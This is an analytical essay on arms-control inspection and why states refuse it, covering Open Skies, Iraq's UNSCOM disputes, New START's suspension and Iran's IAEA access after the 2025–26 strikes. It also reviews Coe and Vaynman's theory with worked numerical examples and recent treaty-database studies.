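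The administration also argued that the treaty was out of date. Marshall Billingslea, its arms control envoy, said that anyone could download commercial satellite pictures "in a matter of seconds". Critics answered that Russia could download them too, so it had little need for an aircraft to find American power stations. The two American arguments are not quite contradictory. Russia had poorer satellites than the United States, and an aircraft can fly beneath cloud and follow a pipeline or railway, so the flights could have been worth more to Moscow than to Washington. But that holds only if commercial pictures are a poor substitute for the flights, and Billingslea said the opposite. American officials also sat on every Russian flight and got copies of the pictures, so they knew more about what Russia photographed from aircraft than about what it photographed from satellites.

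For the allies, commercial pictures were also a poor substitute for treaty images, which all sides accepted as authentic because host and visitor had collected them together. The Pentagon offered to look for ways to give allies more of its own imagery, but Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, pointed out that officials would need time to remove sensitive details from it. He added that opponents would dismiss commercial pictures as doctored or biased.

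Sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers had warned earlier that month that an American exit would let Russia go on photographing American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Members of Congress from both parties objected too. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving formal notice, but the administration did not, on the grounds that Congress could not restrict the president in this way. Because it skipped those four months, the withdrawal took effect before the next presidential term. Money may have played a small part. Senator Tom Cotton, a long-standing critic of the treaty, was pleased that the country would not have to replace its two ageing observation aircraft.

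Pompeo said that the United States might stay if Russia returned to full compliance. When reporters asked what Russia would have to do, Ford said the administration would deal with that "when we encounter it". Russia had just allowed the longer Kaliningrad flight, and an American ambassador had reported in March that it was also becoming more willing to allow flights over a major exercise. If the administration had wanted to use the threat of withdrawal to settle the disputes, it would probably have named its terms. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November, and Pompeo wrote that America was "more secure because of it", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020).

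### Russia's demand for guarantees

After the United States left, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. Ten days before the exit, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had demanded that the remaining members confirm in a legally binding document that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States. He also demanded that they promise not to close any of their territory to Russian flights, even where there were American bases.

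European governments replied that the treaty already covered both points. They were right about the bases, since the treaty opened all its members' territory. Russia did have one grievance. Poland had allegedly refused to let a Russian flight pass over an American missile defence site at Redzikowo, though the flight later went ahead. If a member refused again, Russia would know at once and could publicise the refusal or retaliate.

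The rule on sharing pictures was less clear. SWP says that the treaty banned members from giving them to non-members. But Graef points out in *The Skies are Closing In* that the treaty allowed the pictures to be used only for its own purposes, and a later decision called them sensitive, but neither expressly forbade passing them to a non-member. Russia proposed an amendment to close this gap, and the other members agreed to discuss it, although many thought it unnecessary.

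Nobody can tell whether an ally has copied a digital file, so better wording would not have solved the problem. NATO governments routinely exchange intelligence, and SWP thought Moscow would "rightly suspect" them of sharing these pictures too. The treaty had encouraged trust by letting every member see the same images. After the United States left, the same rule let any of its allies buy pictures of Russia and pass them on.

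It is harder to see what new harm this would have done to Russia. The United States had lawfully received such pictures for 18 years and taken many of them itself, and its satellites could photograph most of the same things. Russia also said it might stay in the treaty if the United States returned, which would have restored full American access. Russia would not have made that offer if its main fear had been American analysts looking at its bases.

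Russia had lost reciprocity, and Graef judged in his Carnegie article that Russia cared more about equal status with the United States than about security. SWP had predicted this seven months earlier. But those motives overlap because flights over the United States had also helped Russia check American nuclear forces.

Russia's conduct that winter fits Graef's view. According to *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, members were due to discuss the amendment on 25 January 2021, but on 22 December 2020 the Russian Foreign Ministry demanded that they accept it in a binding form before 1 January, or Russia would start to withdraw. Sixteen European governments refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking. On 15 January Russia announced that it was beginning the withdrawal procedure.

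That deadline was too short for a serious negotiation over guarantees. Russia may not have planned to leave all along, though. It had paid for new aircraft and cameras, and in October 2020 it replaced the flights it would have made over the United States in 2021 with flights over Europe. Graef thinks that officials who valued the treaty lost an argument with others who put the contest with Washington first, apparently including President Putin. He also blames the Europeans for waiting to see whether Joe Biden would rejoin or Russia would back down.

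As a candidate, Biden had condemned the American withdrawal. But rejoining would probably have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Russia said it would not accept any special procedure to ease a return. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the "wrong message", and on 27 May it told Moscow that the United States would stay out. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June. Three days later his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the chapter was "closed forever", according to *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021). The exit took effect on 18 December 2021, about two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

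### Thirty-two members and little to watch

The remaining 32 members kept the treaty going, but they could no longer fly over the country most of them wanted to watch. Canada, for instance, had made more than half its flights over Russia and Belarus. In October 2021, some governments still applied to fly over Russia the following year, but Russia declined. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, whose members do not observe each other, and the war in Ukraine makes flights there impractical.

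Belarus stayed in the treaty but cannot take part in practice, because it had always used Russian aircraft and has none of its own. At the treaty's review conference in October 2025, its delegate said that Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about hiring one and was told that dialogue was impossible under current political and military conditions. He also said that the two withdrawals had cut the area the treaty covers by 80 per cent, according to *MFA* (2025), a report from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. By land area the loss is nearer 60 per cent, because Canada is still a member.

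Some observation flights continue. In June 2026, Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced that the country would host one that month, according to FENA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina to host international Open Skies observation flight* (2026).

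## Inspection feared as help for an attack: Iraq, Russia and Iran

When Pompeo took the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty, he accused Russia of using photographs from the treaty's flights to plan strikes. Iraq, Russia and Iran have each made a similar complaint about inspectors on the ground. They had more reason to complain than most host states, because the governments pressing for access were trying to overthrow them, bombing them or arming a country at war with them.

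### Iraq's ceasefire terms

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. Iraq had to declare what it had, but UNSCOM could choose undeclared sites to inspect. That August the Council demanded unconditional access to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see. UNSCOM could fly helicopters over the country and used an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq had no right to managed access, and it could not sell its oil freely until the inspectors were satisfied.

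Iraq cheated at first, hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years. Coe and Vaynman point out that this hidden work was discovered only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and had kept poor records, so it later had trouble proving that the weapons were gone.

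After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It concluded that Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Saddam planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Iraq therefore spent about seven years obstructing inspectors who would have found no weapons.

### Palaces and bodyguards

Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them. But he also lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office posed the same problem, because it was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. Inspectors could not question its staff about the hidden weapons without also learning about his security.

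Saddam's fear was well founded. The United States was running a covert campaign to help his opponents overthrow him, and he had survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to co-ordinate with coup plotters. The penetration is better established than the contact with plotters. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM find hidden weapons. Both accounts could be true, since intercepted calls between Saddam's security men might have revealed where both the weapons and Saddam were.

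UNSCOM was especially vulnerable to this kind of misuse because it borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and depended on those governments for intelligence. Even an honest head of the commission could not be sure what the borrowed inspectors told their governments.

The dispute over the palaces became a crisis in the winter of 1997–98. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed with Iraq that diplomats would accompany the inspectors at eight presidential sites. Inspectors visited the sites that spring, but Iraq stopped co-operating with new inspections in August. In December UNSCOM left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the organisations that guarded Saddam. The bombing made his earlier fears look reasonable, though it doesn't prove that inspectors had supplied the targets.

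### How refusal became evidence of guilt

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own security, but this did not change the overall judgement. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had concealed its programmes so well in the past that analysts did not expect to find direct evidence.

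A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt if an innocent state would often refuse as well. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has weapons, and that a guilty Iraq would block a palace visit nine times in ten. If an innocent Iraq would block it only one time in ten, a blocked visit should raise the official's estimate to 90 per cent. If an innocent Iraq, afraid of a coup, would block it eight times in ten, the estimate should rise only to about 53 per cent. American officials seem to have reasoned as if an innocent Iraq would rarely refuse, but Iraq was much closer to the second case.

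Their mistake was understandable, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s when it was hiding weapons programmes. But by 1998 the same behaviour meant something different, and officials who knew about the covert campaign against Saddam had good reason to consider that.

### Competing explanations of Saddam's conduct

The best evidence that Saddam feared for his safety comes from captured recordings of his meetings. Senior officials in the recordings discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings were not meant for a foreign audience, so they are more reliable than Iraq's public complaints.

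Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and after his capture Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness. The British Cabinet had a similar worry about France in 1933. Saddam may well have valued Iran's uncertainty, but that does not explain why he obstructed visits to palaces in particular. He could have bluffed at least as well by turning inspectors away from old weapons factories. Coe and Vaynman think post-war investigators gave this motive too much weight.

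Habit probably mattered too. The people who dealt with UNSCOM had spent years deceiving it, and because Saddam wanted to restart the programmes, they had a reason to protect papers and experts even after the weapons were gone. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far when they write that, without the threat to Saddam's regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Fear for the regime best explains the later pattern of obstruction, but concealment is the best explanation for the early years.

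Iraq eventually opened the palaces. In November 2002, under threat of an American invasion, it admitted inspectors from UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, who entered a presidential palace the following week. Refusing inspections had become more dangerous to Saddam than allowing them. The inspectors had found no stockpiles by March 2003 and wanted more time, but the United States and its allies invaded. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors could always have settled the question, and cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that a thorough search was practical. But that group worked after Saddam had lost power, when its searches could no longer help anyone overthrow him.

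### New START and the bomber bases

Russia's dispute with the United States began with more ordinary complaints. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other 18 times a year. Ten inspections could be at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were for sites with weapons that were not deployed. At a missile base with deployed weapons, for example, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

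The United States tried to restart the inspections in the summer of 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused on 8 August. In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), Russia complained that American allies had closed their airspace to the planes that carried Russian inspectors, and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules. It argued that American inspectors faced no such obstacles, so restarting would give the United States an unfair advantage. The ministry also cited more than 120,000 new Covid cases a day in the United States.

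Russia relied on a clause that lets a host temporarily exempt facilities from inspection "in exceptional cases", and promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems. It exempted every site open to inspection and set no end date, which stretched the clause a long way. Still, the complaint about travel deserved an answer, because a right to inspect is little use if inspectors can't reach the sites. Washington said that its sanctions did not stop Russian inspectors from coming. In September an American official insisted that "the first step is to resume inspections", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The two governments could probably have solved the travel problem by issuing a few flight permits and visas if they had wanted to.

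Russia's reasons for refusing inspections changed over the winter. In December 2022 drones struck Engels and another Russian base used by long-range bombers. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. CNN (2023) reported that he said NATO had equipped the drones and helped Ukraine attack the bases, and that he asked, "And now they want to come and inspect our bases?" NATO's role in the attacks was Putin's allegation, and Washington denied encouraging Ukraine to strike inside Russia.

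Russia's new objection could have been sincere, because the strikes began after August, but changing objections still invites suspicion. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes Putin as saying in February 2023 that the West had one goal, to break up the former Soviet Union and Russia itself. A leader who believed that would be unlikely to welcome American officers at his nuclear bases, even to count weapons.

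It is less clear how much the visits would have helped Ukraine. The bases' locations were already known, and satellites could photograph bombers parked in the open. An inspector might have noticed a gap in the air defences or learned something about the guards' routine. But Ukraine was able to attack without such help. In June 2025, more than five years after the last inspection, it used drones hidden in lorries to hit bombers at several Russian bases.

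Russia could also have exempted its bomber bases and kept its missile and submarine bases open to inspection, which would have fitted its stated worry much better. Instead it stopped all inspections and the regular exchange of data, while promising to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. That suggests it was also using the treaty to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

The United States responded in March 2023 by no longer giving Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, and in June it stopped most notifications about weapons movements. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas, which made Moscow's complaint of the previous summer more accurate than when it was made. Russia lost some information but did not return to the treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no inspections took place during almost six of its fifteen years.

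### Iran after the strikes

Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 and that Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined the attacks, which destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating.

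In late June the Iranian parliament passed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's reasons were that the agency had not condemned the attacks and that the sites were unsafe.

The suspension was partial at first. On 9 September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new war, and all inspections stopped. They resumed around the start of June with a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

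The most urgent question is what happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of it for a year. This uranium was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, so it could contain up to 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency uses as its benchmark for a bomb. The agency calls the problem a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Even if Iran showed inspectors containers of uranium, the inspectors could not assume that nobody had opened them or moved some of the material.

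On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto action in the Council. As of early December Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Bushehr was the only place the agency had inspected in the previous quarter. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, reports in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December that there were no inspectors in the country.

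### Did inspectors help the bombers?

Eslami made the most serious accusation in November 2026, when he said that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). The allegation remains unproved. The agency's standard agreement forbids it to share what it learns, except for what its board needs to see.

But inspectors could have helped an attacker without any leak. The United States sits on the IAEA's board, and for years it received reports on which Iranian plants were operating and how much uranium they held. Anyone planning an American attack would presumably have read them. It is unclear how much the reports added to what Western intelligence already knew, since it had found the underground plant at Fordow before Iran told the IAEA about it in 2009.

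The attackers also had other sources. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*, a Reuters report, says that Israeli operatives inside Iran helped target air defences, missile launchers and commanders in June 2025. The attack that opened the 2026 war hit a compound in Tehran where Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, was meeting his commanders. IAEA inspectors count uranium and would not have known about such a meeting. Europa Press' *Irán sospecha que filtraciones internas de seguridad facilitaron el ataque inicial* (2026) reports that Araghchi suspected leaks inside Iran's security system.

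Iran has a much stronger case for worrying about what inspectors would learn now. To do their job, they would have to find out which equipment has survived and where the enriched uranium is, which is exactly what anyone planning another strike would want to know. Iran cannot hide the uranium's location from inspectors who have to verify the material, whereas Brazil could cover a bearing and still show inspectors the pipes they needed to see. The fear of another strike is plausible, because Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) confirms that the 2026 war again damaged nuclear facilities.

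Yet refusing access did not protect Iran from that war. Inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and the United States and Israel still attacked again. Refusal may have increased the danger, because a government that does not know where 440 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium is may assume the worst, as the United States did about Iraq.

Iran's other arguments are weaker. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in September that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". Unexploded bombs and collapsed tunnels could well make a visit dangerous. But the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) cites the agency's view that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. Inspectors also cannot judge the danger without seeing the sites. And safety does not explain why Iran has withheld an updated written account of its uranium, which would not require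 anyone to enter a tunnel.

Iran also appears to be using access as a bargaining chip. In June 2026 a senior Iranian diplomat said that access to the bombed sites would come only with a final agreement with Washington and an end to all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026). In September President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Lifting sanctions would not protect Iran's tunnels or its secrets, so that demand looks like bargaining, and Iran has little else to trade now that it has lost its enrichment plants. Fear of attack may still be a motive, however, because the same agreement might also promise an end to the attacks.

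The agency has replied mainly on legal grounds. Grossi says that Iran is legally obliged to give access and that nothing allows it to suspend that access. He has also called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", though in that passage he did not name the United States or Israel. Iran wants an explicit condemnation. The agency's board condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but this time one of the attackers is the United States, the board's most powerful member.

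### Which protections an inspectorate could give

Iraq and Iran each wanted some things that the inspectors' organisations could provide and others that only foreign governments could. Everything Russia wanted depended on other governments.

| Host | What it wanted | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Diplomats present at palace visits | The UN, which did so in 1998 |
| Iraq | Inspectors who were not spies | The inspectorate, in part |
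| Iraq | An end to attempts to overthrow Saddam | The United States |
| Russia | Equal access to flights and visas | The United States and transit countries |
| Russia | An end to Western help for Ukrainian strikes | NATO governments |
| Iran | Condemnation of the attacks | The IAEA's board |
| Iran | Secrecy for what inspectors learn | The IAEA, in part |
| Iran | Safety from further attacks | The United States and Israel |
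| Iran | An end to sanctions | The United States and other governments |

UNMOVIC made it harder for intelligence services to place their own people on its teams by hiring inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. It could not rule out infiltration, however, and it still needed governments to suggest where to look.

The IAEA could also tell its board less, for instance by reporting that it had accounted for all 440 kilograms without saying where the uranium was. That would make the reports less useful for choosing targets, but inspectors would still know the location, and Iran would have to trust every one of them. The United States and Israel would have to accept the agency's word on a question they have already gone to war over.

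No inspectorate can promise that a host will not be attacked, but governments can promise not to attack each other. Perkovich notes that under an agreement negotiated in 1988, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their civilian nuclear facilities and undertake not to attack them. Each country could use the other's list to choose targets, but it has promised not to attack any facility on it. The promise is easier to believe because both countries have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Iran has no such deterrent, and Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities to stop it from getting one.

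## Theories of why inspection is refused

Iran's fear that inspectors could help an attacker is an extreme case of a more general problem that political scientists have tried to describe. Two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to whatever settlement an arms race would eventually produce. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect it. Their theory tries to explain why states often refuse.

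### Two conditions for a deal

In their model, one state (the host) might arm, and another (the monitor) wants to prevent this. In each round the monitor either offers to settle their dispute or takes a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to spend money on new weapons. Arming may take several rounds to succeed, and the monitor might notice before it does. Inspectors make this more likely. They may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war or an arms race, because they see more than the weapons they came to check.

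Without a deal, the host arms, and the monitor tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. A deal avoids those costs. The monitor can use part of the saving to reward the host for restraint, and can withdraw the reward if it catches the host cheating. A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions:

- *Transparency*: the chance of detection is high enough that cheating does not pay.
- *Security*: the monitor does not learn so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm the host than to keep the deal.

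If two states can already see enough of each other's arms by other means, such as satellites or spies, they can make a deal without inspections, as the naval powers did in the 1920s. Otherwise, they need inspections like those of the INF Treaty, which are thorough enough to deter cheating but don't reveal so much that the monitor is tempted to take advantage. If no inspection can meet both conditions, the states can't make a deal.

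In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however much the host could gain by arming. The monitor would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save money. They add in an appendix that a host without a deal keeps inspectors out to protect its chances in a conflict, even though everyone in the model knows it is arming.

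How much inspectors expose depends on what lies near the thing they are checking. They could verify a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but to verify a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman see this difference in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which they say gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They warn critics of that gap that Iran might have found a deal that opened those bases too dangerous to accept.

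### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a host gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 15 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p* on average, which falls to zero when *p* is 0.4. Inspectors therefore need at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating to remove the host's expected gain.

Suppose also that each visit has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the cheating, independently of the others. Four visits then give a 34 per cent chance of detection and five give 41 per cent, so five are enough. The deal is worth 6 to the host, minus the harm done by what the visits expose.

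| Arrangement | Detection per visit | Visits needed | Exposure cost per visit | Total exposure cost | Host's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets nearby | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Accepts |
| Many secrets nearby | 0.10 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Refuses |
| Many secrets, behind a screen | 0.08 | 7 | 1 | 7 | Refuses |
| Many secrets, behind a better screen | 0.08 | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 | Accepts |

The screen in the third row halves the exposure from each visit, but it also hides some evidence of cheating, so inspectors need two more visits. The host still refuses. With seven visits, the host accepts only if the screen brings the exposure from each one below about 0.86. Negotiators who judge a screen by a single visit could easily miss this.

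The example treats the harm to the host from exposure as fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm comes from what the monitor might do with what it learns, so a promise not to attack would also reduce that harm, if the host believed the promise.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, explain much of the difference between technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. In the worked example, poor distinguishability would increase the number of visits, and high integration would increase the exposure cost of each. Several technologies from the earlier cases fit this scheme:

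| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles in silos, which satellites can count | Warships, which outsiders can watch without entering the shipyard |
| Hard to distinguish | Uranium enrichment, which needs close inspection but reveals little about other forces | Biotechnology, which needs close inspection and has many unrelated secrets nearby |

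Biotechnology has the worst combination. Daley thinks this made the political disputes over the biological weapons protocol harder to settle, but was not the only reason the protocol failed.

Better sensors may ease this problem, as satellites did for the SALT I agreements, but the same sensors and software can also make spying easier. According to Daley's summary, Vaynman argues that a monitor needs to show that it controls the information it collects. Suppose that new software doubles the chance of detection per visit in the example to 20 per cent, so that three visits are enough instead of five. If it also raises the harm from exposure per visit from 1 to 2.5, the total harm rises from 5 to 7.5, and a host that used to accept inspections now refuses them.

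### Who decides what is adequate

The 40 per cent threshold was calculated from the cheat's exact gains and losses. Real governments do not know these, so they have to choose a standard. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) likewise treats the verdict on compliance as a political judgement.

According to Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), governments in the test ban talks agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought that workable checks would not cost too much. They failed to agree partly because the superpowers inspected each other as adversaries, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy, and partly because opponents of a treaty made the real difficulties worse in order to block one. The history runs up to the Reagan administration's announcement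 that a complete test ban was not an American priority, even if inspectors could verify it satisfactorily.

An opponent of a deal can therefore defeat it just by demanding a higher chance of detection. If legislators in the worked example require 60 per cent instead of 40, inspectors need nine visits instead of five, and even a host with few secrets nearby then refuses.

Some standards are still more reasonable than others because, as Daley points out, instruments have known detection limits and evasion has costs. But people can also misuse technical arguments for political ends. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, draw this lesson from the talks of 1982 to 1990, in which the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the checks for two nuclear testing treaties that they had observed since 1977 without ratifying. They add that the talks produced new procedures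 and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance.

*The politics of verification*, a book chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of the Reagan administration, which said that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable. One analysis found that many administration officials opposed any ban. The technical problem was real, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. That made the argument more useful to officials who opposed a ban for other reasons.

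Demands for inspection can be insincere too. During the SALT I talks, President Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Smith wrote that Nixon must have known Moscow was unlikely to accept. In the negotiating records SIPRI cites, the United States made 20 proposals that included intrusive monitoring and the Soviet Union made six. SIPRI doubts that we can infer much from these numbers about what either government would have allowed at home.

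### Testing the theories on the earlier cases

Coe and Vaynman's theory best explains refusals when one side could have used the information from inspections in a war. According to SIPRI, the United States had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces in 1955 but lacked accurate information about where to aim them. Eisenhower's proposed Open Skies flights would have supplied it, so the theory predicts the Soviet refusal. Iraq's obstruction after 1996 also fits.

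The INF Treaty also fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but it shows why the theory is hard to test. They conclude from memoirs and Politburo records that Soviet leaders came to see their military's resistance to inspection more as a way of hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence than of protecting Soviet strength. So both the inspections on offer and the leaders' estimate of the risk had changed. Coe and Vaynman measure that risk largely by what officials believed about it, and an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons has an incentive to call its inspections dangerous.

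The model has to be extended to cover other cases. It assumes that a monitor exploits what it learns by attacking or out-arming the host. France was unlikely to do either to Britain in 1933, and Britain's greatest worry was that France, which it had promised to defend, would stop believing the promise. West German and Japanese companies feared their competitors rather than an army. They also resented inspections that American companies escaped, and the model doesn't account for fairness between competitors.

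The model also assumes that the monitor responds to cheating whenever doing so is in its interest, without first having to accuse the cheater publicly. It therefore cannot explain why no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The timing also weakens this theory. In September 2000, Mahley was confident that the United States could protect its secrets, but in July 2001 he rejected the protocol. Biotechnology had not become harder to inspect in between, but a new administration had taken office. The protocol might have failed anyway because of a dispute over export controls, which had little to do with what inspectors would see.

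Russia at first hesitated over the Open Skies Treaty for both military and political reasons. *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London verification research centre, reports that the Russian parliament distrusted the treaty as a tool for spying and was at odds with President Yeltsin. Parliament approved the treaty in 2001, after Putin's election, trial flights with members of parliament on board and a decline in Russia's own reconnaissance satellites. The treaty had become more useful to Russia, although the flights would reveal as much about the country as before. When Russia left twenty years later, losing equality with the United States seems to have mattered more to it than anything the flights photographed.

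Coe and Vaynman respond to explanations based on domestic politics by arguing that hawks can block treaties only because inspections are usually dangerous. If inspections were safe, each side could allow enough of them to satisfy the other's hawks. This argument is persuasive for the INF Treaty, but it does not account for officials who would reject a treaty even if inspectors could verify compliance.

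Governments also have to want a deal. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the leaders of today's great powers see little harm in failing to agree, and worry that if they seem eager the other side will demand concessions elsewhere. A Russian official who wanted to revive nuclear arms control, for example, would have to persuade colleagues who preferred to save it as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. This explanation fits Russia's suspension of New START better than any theory about what inspectors might see at a missile base, and it seems to fit Iran's demand for an end to sanctions too.

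The cases suggest that the model is more useful for identifying deals that could never have worked than for explaining why governments give up deals they could have had. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But that figure is the total cost of those races, so it does not show how much governments would have saved if inspections had been safer.

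### The Uppsala treaty data

Scholars can choose cases that suit a theory, so a larger sample would help. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database from Uppsala University that covers arms control agreements since 1817. Several teams analysed the database during the April 2026 research sprint that also produced Wan and colleagues' verification scores.

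Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international organisation inspected under 47 per cent. One reason to use an organisation is that a hundred states cannot easily all inspect each other. Another is that its findings are harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside inspectorate could remove the danger of exposure if it told the monitor only whether the host was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, though, and UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows how they can lose that trust.

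*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that international organisations were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. These figures count what treaties provide for, which can be very different from what inspectors do. For example, the challenge procedure for chemical weapons has never been used. Chennery and colleagues also assigned the 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements, whereas Leklem and Maheshwari counted 33 agreements for the same mechanisms.

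Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, tested whether strict verification discourages states from ratifying treaties they have signed. Across 128 agreements, they found no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms and the share of signatories that failed to ratify. If anything, that share was slightly lower for treaties with more mechanisms.

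This finding seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman, but it is a weak test of their theory. The database records agreements, so it leaves out the Baruch Plan, the complete test ban that failed in 1963 and the biological weapons protocol. If Coe and Vaynman are right, negotiators usually remove intolerable inspections, or give up, before anyone signs. The treaties that survive should then cause little trouble at ratification, as they do in the data. Counting mechanisms is also a crude way to measure intrusiveness, because a single visit to one of Saddam's palaces could reveal more than a dozen cameras in a uranium store would. Sánchez García and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most failures to ratify, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research.

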